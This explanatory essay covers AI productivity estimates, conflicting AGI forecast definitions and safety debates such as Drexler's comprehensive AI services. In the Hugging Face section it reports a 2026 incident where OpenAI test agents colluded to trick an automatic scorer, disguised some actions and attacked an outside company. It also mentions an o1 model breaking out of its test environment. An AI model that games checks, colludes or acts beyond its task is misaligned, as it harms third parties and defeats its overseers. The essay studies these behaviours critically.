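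Anthropic used Acemoglu's general method with its own data. In November 2025 it had its model Claude estimate how long the tasks in 100,000 conversations would have taken without AI. The estimated time saving averaged about 80 per cent. Anthropic calculated that if everyone adopted such models over ten years, American labour productivity would grow by an extra 1.8 percentage points a year. In January 2026 it allowed for tasks that Claude fails to complete, which lowered the estimate to about one point.

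The 80 per cent may well be too high, because Anthropic sells Claude and also used it to estimate the savings, and because people choose to give Claude the tasks it is good at. But the comparison shows that the method determines little of the answer. Acemoglu and Anthropic both used Hulten's theorem, yet Acemoglu got less than a tenth of a percentage point a year and Anthropic got more than ten times as much, because they used different figures for savings and rates of adoption.

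In 2025, Erdil, Besiroglu and others at Epoch turned the case for explosive growth into a model called GATE. In the model, investment buys computing power, which lets AI do more tasks, and the extra output pays for more investment. Growth can become extremely fast under these assumptions, but they presented GATE as a tool for exploring the assumptions and warned against treating its output as precise forecasts.

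Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti of Stanford reached a very different conclusion in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026). They also assumed that machines would take over more and more tasks, including research tasks. Growth accelerated in their model, but output was only 4 per cent higher by 2040 than it would otherwise have been, and 19 per cent higher by 2060.

They attribute this to "weak links", tasks that hold back everything else. Suppose a product takes ten steps of one hour each. If AI does five of them instantly, a worker can make twice as many products, and if it does nine, ten times as many. The one remaining human step still takes an hour, however good AI becomes at the other nine. If AI can do that step too, human time no longer limits production.

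| Estimate | AI assumed | Tasks affected | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs (2023, repeated in 2025) | Generative AI | About 25% of US work | Ten years from widespread adoption | Productivity about 15% higher |
| Acemoglu (2024) | Generative AI and computer vision, with no scientific revolution | 4.6% | Ten years | Total factor productivity at most 0.66% higher |
| Penn Wharton (2025) | Generative AI | About 40% of GDP exposed | To 2035 | GDP 1.5% higher |
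| Anthropic (2025, revised 2026) | Claude as it was in 2025 | Tasks like those in its conversations | Ten years, ending in universal adoption | About 1 extra point of productivity growth a year |
| Erdil and Besiroglu (2023); GATE (2025) | AI that can eventually replace people | Nearly all | Starts when such AI arrives | Growth of 30% a year is plausible |
| Jones and Tonetti (2026) | Machines that gradually take over most tasks | A growing share, with some left to people | To 2060 | Output 19% higher |

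### Technology or economics?

Nearly all of the gap between Acemoglu's and Goldman Sachs's estimates comes from different economic assumptions, mainly about how many tasks firms will find worth automating and how much they will save. Both could accept the same test results for a model and still keep their estimates, so data on costs and adoption would do more to settle the disagreement than another benchmark.

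Those two differ from Erdil and Besiroglu mostly because they consider different technologies. A system that helps with a quarter of office work would not start the process Erdil and Besiroglu describe, because people would still have to do the rest and nobody can manufacture more people. Acemoglu could fully accept their argument about AI workers and still keep his forecast for the decade if he thought such workers were more than ten years away.

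Technology and economics are harder to separate in Jones and Tonetti's disagreement with Epoch. They disagree partly about how long people will keep doing some tasks, which is a question about AI and robots. They also disagree about how badly those tasks would hold back the rest of the economy, an economic disagreement that would remain even if they agreed on every date. The example of the ten steps suggests that the two questions matter together, because weak links in human work may decide the result even when AI can do almost everything, but disappear once it can do everything.

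The pooling mistake is easy to make with these estimates. The 22 per cent of American businesses that reported using AI in July 2026 were mostly using tools of the kind that Goldman Sachs and Acemoglu studied. Their experience is good evidence of which of those two estimates is closer to the truth, but much weaker evidence for growth of 30 per cent a year, which depends on AI that can replace the workers now using those tools.

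## How definitions change forecast dates

In the summer of 2026, someone looking up when AGI would arrive could have found August 2028, October 2032 or 2050, each from a well-known forecasting group. The forecasters disagreed somewhat about how fast AI was improving, but they were also forecasting different events. Combining their dates into one makes it harder to tell how much each difference contributes to the disagreement.

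### Pooling forecasts of different events

Suppose a survey asks 100 people when "AGI" will arrive and doesn't define it. Half of them have in mind a system that can do most office tasks, and half have in mind one that can run a laboratory for years without help. A common way to combine their answers is to average the probabilities:

F(t) = Σ wₖ Fₖ(t)

Here t is a date, k is a group of respondents, and Fₖ(t) is the probability that group k gives to its own event happening by t. The weight wₖ is usually the group's share of the respondents, so the weights add up to 1. Σ means adding up over all the groups, and F(t) is the pooled probability. Statisticians call the result a mixture.

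Suppose the first group spreads its forecast evenly from the start of 2026 to the start of 2030, and the second from the start of 2040 to the start of 2060. At the start of 2030, the first group is certain that its event has happened, while the second gives its event no chance of having happened. If the groups are weighted equally, the pooled probability is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. It stays at 0.5 until the start of 2040, so every date in between is a median. A journalist who picked the middle date would report that experts expect AGI in 2035, though neither group expects its event to happen in that decade.

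The median is also very unstable. With 51 people in the first group and 49 in the second, it falls in December 2029. If two people switch from the first group to the second, it moves to May 2040.

The pooled probability is the chance that the event a randomly chosen respondent had in mind will have happened by a given date, which is little use to someone who cares about one particular event. A forecast with two separate humps doesn't prove that respondents had different events in mind. The same curve would appear if they all meant the same event and half of them were much more optimistic, so it is necessary to check what the question said.

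### What the questions ask

The August 2028 date answers Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), a question on a website where anyone can submit forecasts. A single system has to pass four tests, all of which Metaculus considers easy for a typical college-educated person:

- pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, by passing for a human in written conversation
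- score at least 90 per cent on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a reader can tell what a pronoun refers to
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play

A company couldn't meet these criteria by combining a chatbot with a separate game-playing program. The Metaculus question resolves when someone demonstrates a system that meets them or its developers credibly state that it does. If people dispute this, the question's author and two AI experts decide by vote.

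On 26 July 2026, the median forecast listed on Metaculus was 23 August 2028, from about 1,800 forecasters. In August 2025 it had been 19 April 2027, so the median moved 16 months later while AI models improved a great deal, possibly because companies have little to gain from running some of these tests. A trader in the prediction market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* bet against it because of the Atari game and the requirement for a unified system.

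A stricter question on the same site, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, had a median forecast of October 2032, with about 1,900 forecasters. To count, a system must pass a two-hour Turing test that includes images, audio and difficult questions from the judges. It must also assemble a detailed model car from written instructions, using suitable robotic equipment, so a language model that outdid everyone at office work would not count if it couldn't do this. The system must average 90 per cent on a broad test of academic and professional knowledge, with at least 75 per cent in every subject, and solve 90 per cent of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt.

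The 2050 date comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports a survey from April and May. The institute's definition of AGI leaves out physical work but is otherwise much more demanding. A commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in that job. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. A footnote describes the event differently, as beating the top human performance on the vast majority of such tasks.

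The panel members were forecasting when more than half of the panel would agree that such a system existed. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that this would happen before 2100, and the 2050 date assumes that it does. Someone with these views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at half of 80 per cent, or 40 per cent. On the same assumption, the experts' forecast reaches 75 per cent in 2065, so the overall probability would reach 50 per cent in about 2057. A headline saying that experts think AGI is more likely than not by 2050 is therefore about seven years too early.

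The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts narrower milestones. One is an "automated coder", a system that could replace all the programmers at a leading AI company. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), reports that the group has also adopted a milestone called "top-human-expert-dominating AI", meaning AI that matches or exceeds the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. Programming is one of those tasks, so the automated coder should arrive first, or at the same time. One person can therefore consistently forecast quite different dates for the two milestones.

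People also change their dates while keeping the same definition. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023-2026* (2026), a forum post that follows individual forecasters, found that only one of them moved to an earlier date during 2025. Everyone who changed a date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier.

### How much is definitional?

Sarma and colleagues say that "much apparent disagreement" about AGI dates reflects different definitions and targets. They distinguish three stages: a system with the ability exists, companies put it into wide use, and society measurably changes. These stages can be far apart. After American manufacturers first adopted electricity, productivity gains took two to four decades to appear across whole sectors. A computer scientist who forecasts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right.

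The two Metaculus questions also support the claim. Many of the same users probably answered both, so most of the four-year difference must come from the events themselves. The review itself unintentionally provides another example. It first defines "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) as machines outperforming humans at every task. Later it defines HLMI as carrying out most professions at least as well as a typical human, and attributes this much weaker definition to a survey that used the stronger one. Language models drafted most of the review, and Sarma and colleagues list conflating distinct concepts among the errors they had to correct.

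That survey is also the best evidence that definitions explain less than they seem to. AI Impacts, a research group, has run it several times, and the 2023 round received answers from 2,778 AI researchers. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report the answers to two questions:

- HLMI arrives when machines, without human help, can do every task better than people and at lower cost.
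- Full automation of labour arrives when, for any occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than human workers.

For both questions, respondents were told to consider what was feasible and ignore whether anyone would adopt it. The pooled forecast gave a 50 per cent chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation by 2116.

An occupation consists of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can do every occupation too. Full automation should therefore arrive no later than HLMI, but the respondents put it 69 years later. The gap was also more than 60 years in 2016 and 2022.

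Grace and colleagues don't know why the dates differ. They note that only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about full automation, people had to forecast when four jobs, including surgeon, would be automated, and then think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought of a job that is very hard to automate may give a later date than someone who has only read the words "every task". Researchers could test this guess by asking people to name the hardest task before they forecast HLMI.

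In a second comparison, both groups of respondents read the same definition. One group received a probability and named a year, while the other received a year and gave a probability. The first group's answers put a 50 per cent chance of HLMI 17 years away, and the second group's put it 34 years away.

The gap between tasks and occupations appears in the individual survey answers, so the method of pooling them did not create it. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports that, among people who named a year for a 50 per cent chance, the median answer was 20 years for tasks and 70 years for occupations.

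He prefers to combine the two questions, which gives a median of 2073, because he thinks they ask about essentially the same thing and because publishing two dates lets people choose the one they like. Of the seven academic articles he found that reported either date, six gave only the date for tasks and one gave both. Selective reporting is a real problem, but the combined date hides the gap between the two answers, which is the most surprising result in the survey. If the respondents took the questions to be about different events, the combined date also has the problem shown in the mixture example.

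Adamczewski also found a real split among respondents who had all read the same definition. Their probabilities for full automation by 2080 or 2100 formed one large cluster near zero and another near 100 per cent.

AI Impacts published a newer round of the survey in September 2026, using answers that 1,580 researchers gave in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, gives the dates as 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for full automation, and says the reason for the gap is still unclear. Only about 10 per cent of those invited replied, and researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented.

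| Forecast | What has to happen | Includes physical work? | Date with a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" (July 2026) | One system passes four fairly easy tests | No | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" (July 2026) | One system passes four harder tests | Yes | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts (April–May 2026) | Most of the panel agrees that AI outperforms strong professionals in all mainly non-physical jobs | No | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
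| AI Impacts, HLMI (December 2024) | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | Yes | 2042 |
| AI Impacts, full automation (December 2024) | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | Yes | 2098 |

Definitions do not explain most of the differences between the forecasts. The more demanding event has the later date in the two Metaculus questions, but not in the other groups' forecasts. HLMI includes surgery and plumbing, while the Forecasting Research Institute's AGI does not, yet HLMI has the earlier date. The institute also requires a product on sale and agreement from a majority of the panel, which would add some delay. But that delay would have to be longer than the time needed to automate all physical work, and the institute's experts answered more than a year later, when AI was considerably better. Probably the two groups hold different beliefs about AI, the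 way the questions were asked affected their answers, or both.

### Disagreements that survive a fixed question

People given the same definition may still forecast different events. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) describes a survey of 103 AI researchers by the news site Cybernews in early October 2026. The survey defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't trained for. About 22 per cent said that AGI already existed, 24 per cent expected it within two years, and 4 per cent thought it impossible. The researchers could all try much the same products, so their disagreement about whether AGI already exists is probably largely about how wide "a wide range" has to be.

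The Forecasting Research Institute also asked a much more precise question. METR, a group that tests AI systems, measures the length of the software tasks a model can complete at a chosen success rate, where length is the time a human expert would need. The institute asked when a model would succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of eight hours or more. The median answers still spanned nine years, from 2028 among superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting) to 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public.

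The same three groups gave similar forecasts for the record at the end of 2026, expecting 3.4, 3.5 and 3 hours respectively. Going from 3.4 hours to eight takes less than one and a quarter doublings, and the record had already doubled before the survey closed, from 1.5 hours to just over three. The experts' date of 2030 therefore implies that progress will slow sharply. Some experts may have had good reasons to expect that, and others may not have compared their two answers.

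Experts also disagree with each other. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports earlier results from the institute's panel. The median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous mathematics problems. But a quarter of the experts put the chance at 81 per cent or more, and another quarter at 30 per cent or less. The phrase "substantially help" is a little vague, but hardly vague enough to explain such a large gap. Across all the panel's questions, disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in the forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the rest.

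Sarma and colleagues are therefore right that definitions explain much of the difference between headline dates, and any comparison of two such dates should start with the questions asked. Definitions explain much less of the disagreement among people who answer the same question. Among respondents in 2023 who named a year by which HLMI would have a 50 per cent chance of arriving, the middle 70 per cent of answers ranged from 7 to 50 years away. Sarma and colleagues accept that substantial disagreement remains when definitions are fixed, even between people who work in the same organisation and look at the same data.

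Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether AI will speed up its own development. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a pilot study that asked how likely AI was to progress as much in two years as it did in the six from 2018 to 2024. Experts in AI forecasting gave a median of 20 per cent and superforecasters gave 8 per cent. On the assumption that AI was already better than human researchers at month-long projects, the estimate rose to 18 per cent, presumably from the superforecasters' 8. If so, the two groups may disagree mainly about whether AI will get that good soon, and less about what would happen afterwards.

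Interviews suggest that researchers also disagree about the later stage. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers, who broadly agreed that AI agents would get better at coding and mathematics and gradually turn from assistants into autonomous AI developers. Their predictions diverged after that point, but 20 of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

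## Safety arguments about advanced AI

Public arguments about AI safety are often less specific than the worry about automating AI research, and people make two opposite mistakes. Some attribute a danger of autonomous, goal-directed systems to everything called AI. Others see that limited products behave well and assume the same of everything called AI, including systems that nobody has built yet. People made similar mistakes about nanotechnology, a label that covered both nanobots and sunscreen.

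### Alarm and reassurance

The alarming argument usually starts from a point that the philosopher Nick Bostrom made in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Whatever a system's long-term goal is, it will usually be easier to achieve if the system keeps running, gains resources and improves its own abilities. Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence. The argument then goes:

1. A very capable system with open-ended goals will tend to gather power and resist shutdown.
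2. AI is becoming very capable.
3. So AI will tend to gather power and resist shutdown.

The argument shifts from systems with open-ended goals in premise 1 to anything called AI in premise 2. A translation program can become much better without having any goal beyond translating the next sentence. Loan-scoring software can seriously harm the people it scores, but not by resisting shutdown.

Someone could repair the argument by adding that AI becomes more goal-directed as it becomes more capable. In *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that training an AI system to be more effective tends to make it more driven, whether or not its engineers want a docile tool. One of their examples is an OpenAI model, o1, that broke out of its test environment to fix a faulty test. They add that companies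 are trying to build agents anyway, because customers want them. This is a reasonable argument about systems that companies train on long, difficult tasks, but it gives no reason to expect loan-scoring software to become goal-directed.

The reassuring argument has the same structure:

1. The AI products people use do limited jobs and stop when someone tells them to.
2. Advanced AI will be a better version of the same technology.
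3. So advanced AI will do limited jobs and stop when someone tells it to.

Premise 2 is about a different kind of system here too, though this is harder to notice because a chatbot and an agent may run on the same model. A chatbot is often safe because it has few tools, its conversations are short, and a person reads the answer before anything happens. Its safety record is therefore much weaker evidence about the same model working alone for days with access to other computers. To repair this argument, someone would have to show that AI systems can become extremely capable and still have narrow limits.

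### Drexler's services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) is the most detailed attempt to show this. In his work on nanotechnology, Drexler had earlier replaced the roaming assembler with a factory of specialised machines, and he did something similar for AI. Most writers on superintelligence imagined a single agent with a mind-like structure and goals of its own. Drexler began with what AI systems do for people, such as translating, recognising images and driving. He called these services and argued that they could eventually cover every task people want done, at a superhuman level, without any one system having all the abilities.

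The most important AI service is making new services. If someone wants software to design spacecraft and none exists, some AI systems could interpret the request, others could propose and build a design, and others could test it. Together, these systems would have general ability. Drexler calls this "comprehensive AI services" and says "comprehensive" means effectively the same as "general" in AGI.

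He also had a different account of how AI might improve itself. In the usual story a machine rewrites its own program, becomes cleverer, and rewrites it again. Drexler's argument has simpler premises:

1. Advances in AI will gradually automate all human tasks.
2. AI research consists of human tasks.
3. So advances in AI will gradually automate AI research.

Neither premise involves a machine that modifies itself or has goals. Progress could become very fast even if each system stayed fixed after release. Drexler thinks people overlook this because they confuse learning with competence. We call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for solving problems. An expert who could no longer form lasting memories would still be intelligent in the second sense, and so is released software that has stopped learning.

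Drexler's argument about goals used another of Bostrom's ideas, the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. People usually cite it as a warning that a brilliant machine could have terrible goals, but Drexler pointed out that its goal could also be to translate one sentence. Knowing about history, chemistry and sport would help such a system, but acquiring power would not, because that would take far longer than the translation. He argued that training for speed and quality removes wasted effort, so a well-optimised component would have "no spare time to daydream about world domination".

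A task with a narrow subject also needs limits on time and resources to be safe. Drexler recalls Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, remarking that the goal of playing the best possible game of chess could justify turning all available resources into chess-playing machinery. Drexler thinks practically all useful tasks have such limits or could easily have them.

Others had argued that a large set of advanced systems would behave as one agent anyway. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose choices meet certain consistency conditions acts as if maximising some numerical measure of value. Drexler replied that this is a very weak requirement. A system that acts only once can't be inconsistent, and a group of consistent agents need not maximise anything as a group. He accepted that an economy of AI services would accumulate resources and technology, as the present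 economy does, but thought it misleading to describe either economy as having a will.

He also denied that the services would necessarily conspire against their users. He thought collusion was easiest among a few similar systems that deal with each other repeatedly, can see what the others do and can still succeed if one occasionally defects. It would be hard among many different systems with different information and no memory of earlier tasks, if a single honest critic could expose the plan. Developers could choose to use such a varied group, and would often want to, because varied proposals and independent critics produce better answers.

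Drexler concluded that classic, self-modifying agents "offer no compelling value", but he thought someone would probably build them unless others actively prevented it. He also listed dangers from the services themselves. For example, criminals could use them, and a system that learned to move money into an account might crash a power grid to profit from falling share prices. He wrote that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents.

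He offered the model both as a description of where AI was going and as advice to developers. The advice could be good even if the description proved wrong.

### Do agents beat tools?

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay that predates Drexler's report, Gwern argued that AI systems that only give information will lose to systems that act. The argument is partly economic, because a business that waits for a person to approve every step will be slower than one that doesn't. Agents can also become more intelligent, because they can choose which data to look at and which calculations to run, and so learn to think more efficiently.

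Companies have behaved as if agents were worth more. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, describes a fierce race for market share among OpenAI, its competitors and start-ups, and thinks the only question is when agents will be everywhere. Drexler did not expect AI to remain purely advisory, a prediction that this race refutes. He wrote that people would want systems that plan and act, and he counted agents with limited tasks among the services. Refuting him would require evidence that agents with open-ended goals outcompete agents that finish a job and report back, and the race for market share doesn't provide it.

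The evidence on intelligence is mixed. Language models acquired most of their knowledge from existing text, without acting in the world. Companies then used trial and reward to make the models better at long tasks. Gwern was right about the value of this later training, but much of the models' intelligence came from the earlier training on text.

Drexler's description has a bigger problem with specialisation. In *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, Barnett (2023) still agreed with much of the report but thought it had neglected foundation models, the large general models that developers adapt to many uses. Barnett had understood Drexler, perhaps unfairly, to mean that developers would train a new model from scratch for each task in the economy. In practice, one language model does many of these tasks. Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years* restated his case to take account of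 language models and again treated general intelligence as a property of flexible systems of services. Developers can divide work among several copies of one model, but the copies are likely to share faults, so they are poor at catching each other's mistakes. Drexler's protection against collusion also depended on variety among systems.

Ngo (2019), in *Comments on CAIS*, accepts that AI services will become superhuman in many ways before any single system does, but doubts Drexler's account of what will follow. Humans are the only example of general intelligence so far, and they learned by interacting with the world in a fairly unconstrained way. If researchers train AI agents like this and then sell their work as a service, Ngo argues, the agents won't have the limits that Drexler predicts, because an agent can provide a service and still have broader goals. Ngo also thinks that many complex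 tasks don't divide neatly into parts, and that a collection of services may come to resemble a single goal-directed agent. If so, Drexler could be wrong about the most dangerous stage of AI even if he is right about the next one.

The forum post *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* adds that anyone who can build safe, obedient systems can probably use the same methods to build dangerous ones. Drexler had largely conceded this. The post quotes him saying that the importance of concerns about agents is "assumed, not debated". The remaining disagreement is about whether safe services will come first, and whether people could use them to control later agents.

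### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software by launching tens of thousands of agents, each with its own task. It intended to keep the agents isolated from one another, but many communicated, and some attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the most detailed outside account of what they did.

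Each agent had instructions to use one particular weakness in the software and a warning that other approaches would fail. But the test's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the targets can't be broken into that way, which they hadn't intended. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and some found signs of other agents. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

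METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it into passing them, and were less interested in stealing the answers. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the same title, the agents had found a universal cheat within four hours. They didn't rely on it because they assumed in their written reasoning that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the answer. Much of their work over the following days, including the attack on another company, was an attempt to get around this check, which OpenAI hadn't set up.

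This counts against part of Drexler's argument. Each agent in July had a definite task with an end, as he recommended, but its behaviour still spread far beyond the task, more like Minsky's chess player than Drexler's translator. Drexler thought that strong optimisation for a limited task would remove irrelevant activity. That holds only if the score and the task are the same thing. When the task is impossible but a passing score might still be possible, optimising for the score leads away from the task.

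The incident is a less direct test of what Drexler said about collusion. He expected large numbers of agents to make collusion harder, yet hundreds of agents colluded. However, about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack were copies of one internal research model, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. They were trying to satisfy the same scorer, could read each other's messages for days, and didn't need every agent to take part. One agent, quoted in a LessWrong forum discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, called the activity malicious and stayed out of it, but the attack went ahead. OpenAI's arrangement therefore had most of the features that Drexler had warned about. His preferred arrangement might have prevented collusion, but his claim that developers can "readily" avoid it looks too optimistic, since OpenAI tried to keep the agents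 apart and failed.

Ngo's prediction that services might merge into something like one agent has somewhat more support. One agent became a coordinator and, while active, sent about a tenth of all the work assignments. Others passed on parts of their assignments. Some ran experiments to help the rest, even though doing so would probably make them fail their own tasks. METR thinks the group reached milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. But the agents also duplicated work and sometimes came into conflict, and during the period METR studied they never found the general method of fooling the scorer that they wanted. They resembled a badly managed company more than a single agent. One researcher also told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, so they may have been misapplying a learned habit.

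The incident is strong evidence that agents can pursue a narrow goal by harmful means, and that written instructions may not stop them. Of the 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for some hours before the attack, more than 90 per cent joined it, although agents acknowledged in their reasoning that it was outside their task and unethical. The incident is much weaker evidence that they had lasting ambitions of their own. About 7 per cent of the records that METR examined contained actions that agents had disguised, but these were small experiments, and the stated purpose was always to fool the scorer, not people. The investigation did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

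The reassuring argument also has a problem. GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale to the public, but for the test OpenAI had turned off filters that METR thinks would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. A customer who had found Sol helpful and harmless had used it with its filters on and in a limited setting, and so could not tell how much of the good behaviour came from the model, the filters or the setting.

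METR's findings are provisional. Three investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices, and the records were so long that they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation. They noticed no lies in its analysis but weren't confident that they would have caught one. OpenAI could also remove confidential material from the report, though METR says nothing important to its conclusions was lost except where noted. A commenter on LessWrong criticised OpenAI for these terms and called for the kind of access that American transport accident investigators have.

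### Is AI building AI?

The July incident was about what agents will do. Another set of worries is about how fast AI will improve, and here people often cite Anthropic's figures for its own model, Claude. In "When AI builds itself", published in June 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had written over 80 per cent of the code the company merged (accepted into its software) in May. The popular argument runs roughly as follows:

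1. Claude writes most of Anthropic's code.
2. So AI is building AI.
3. When AI builds AI, progress feeds on itself and becomes explosive.
4. So explosive progress has begun.

Premise 3 uses "building" in a different sense from premise 2, where it means writing code under human direction. In premise 3 it means doing enough of the whole job, from choosing a question to judging the result, that people no longer determine how fast the work goes.

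Anthropic has published two other figures that help separate these meanings. In September it estimated that Claude had "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. It has also reported no sustained doubling in the pace of progress that it could attribute to AI. All three figures are consistent, and each is relevant to a different safety argument.

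The 80 per cent figure matters most for arguments about how well people check AI-written code. Some of the code that Claude writes may train or monitor later models. A mistake in that code, or a flaw that a model inserted deliberately, could weaken the tools people use to control those models. This worry applies even if progress doesn't get faster. How serious it is depends on how carefully people review the code, which the percentage of lines written doesn't measure.

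The 26 per cent figure is about who directs the research. Whoever leads a project decides which experiments to run and when a result is good enough, so people have fewer chances to notice mistakes as Claude's share grows. The figure covers only work under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, which could bias them in either direction. The rise within six months is probably more informative than the exact level, if the ratings were made the same way throughout.

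Only the figure on doubling bears directly on an intelligence explosion. AI could write most of the code without doubling the pace of research, because the remaining human work holds research back, as weak links do in Jones and Tonetti's model. Suppose that writing code takes up 40 per cent of a research project and that Claude does 80 per cent of the coding instantly. The project then takes 32 per cent less time, so research goes about 1.5 times as fast. If Claude instead did 26 per cent of all the work instantly, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. The calculation leaves out the extra experiments that faster coding makes possible, but also the time people spend correcting Claude's mistakes.

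The lack of a doubling is only modestly reassuring, because a company can confirm a sustained acceleration only after it has lasted for some time. It is also hard to say how much progress is due to AI when a company is buying more chips and hiring more people.

All this is close to the process Drexler described, in which people automate research one task at a time and the resulting model is a separate product. He thought such a process could become extremely fast without any agent having goals of its own, and could bring misuse, accidents and economic disruption sooner than people expected. So even someone who is certain that language models will never have goals of their own has a reason to watch how fast this process moves.

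Sarma and colleagues regard the automation of AI research as the most relevant early sign of rapid gains. They suggest that governments should revise any assumption of slow progress if AI systems substantially automate more than 50 per cent of AI research. Anthropic passed that mark some time ago if the measure is the share of its code that AI writes, but it is about halfway there if the measure is the share of research that Claude leads. A trigger like this won't work unless people agree in advance on what to measure.

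### Where rules draw the line

Lawmakers and companies also have to decide which systems their rules cover. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, classifies some systems by their use. Software that assesses people's credit or sorts job applications is generally "high-risk", however simple it is. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which show "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. If training a model took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, the law presumes that it poses a "systemic risk", and its developer must assess and reduce that risk.

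This structure avoids both mistakes fairly well. A lender has to follow rules about data and human oversight but doesn't have to show that its software won't seek power. A developer of a very large model can't avoid the second set of duties by arguing that its product is only a chatbot.

Like size in nanometres, the amount of computation is a rough guide to danger, because better methods can produce the same abilities with less computing. The European Commission can also consider a model's autonomy and its access to tools. More seriously, the European definition leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. OpenAI never intended to release the research model behind most of the July attack, so the definition might not have covered it.

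Company frameworks separate AI risks by hazard. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has separate thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself, each with a "High" and a "Critical" level. In September 2026 OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. This classification is more useful than an announcement about AGI because it identifies the danger and implies nothing about whether Astra could help someone make a pathogen.

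The self-improvement threshold is similarly specific. One way for a model to reach the Critical level is to produce a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustain that pace for several months, whereas writing 80 per cent of the code would not be enough.

These thresholds measure what a model can do. OpenAI knew that its agents might be good at hacking, because it was testing their hacking ability in July, but it failed to prevent them from working together and attacking a target that nobody had given them. The 2025 framework listed long-range autonomy and the undermining of safeguards as subjects for research but set no thresholds for them.

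A third approach appears in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Superintelligence usually means AI that greatly exceeds human ability across most fields, but a company can keep these promises about how it is run without deciding whether any of its models is superintelligent. That is an advantage, given how long people have argued about "AGI". However, the title may lead the public to think that the accord deals only with a distant technology, or that a company has superintelligence under control because it has appointed an auditor.

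The table compares how the three approaches apply to three kinds of system.

| Approach | Loan-scoring software | General-purpose chatbot on sale | Research model kept inside a company |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Covered as a high-risk use | The model behind it is covered | Possibly not covered |
| OpenAI's framework | Not covered | Covered, one hazard at a time | Covered in principle |
| White House accord | Probably not covered | Covered if the company keeps its promises | Covered if its controls extend to research |

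### Risks that combine

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh objects to handling risks one at a time. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), she distinguishes a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, from an "accumulative" one. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller harms gradually weaken a society until a shock it could once have survived makes it collapse. These harms include manipulation, surveillance, cyberattacks, loss of trust and economic disruption, and each can make the others worse. For example, fabricated videos might teach people to distrust official announcements. A later cyberattack on the electricity supply would then do more damage because fewer people would believe the emergency instructions.

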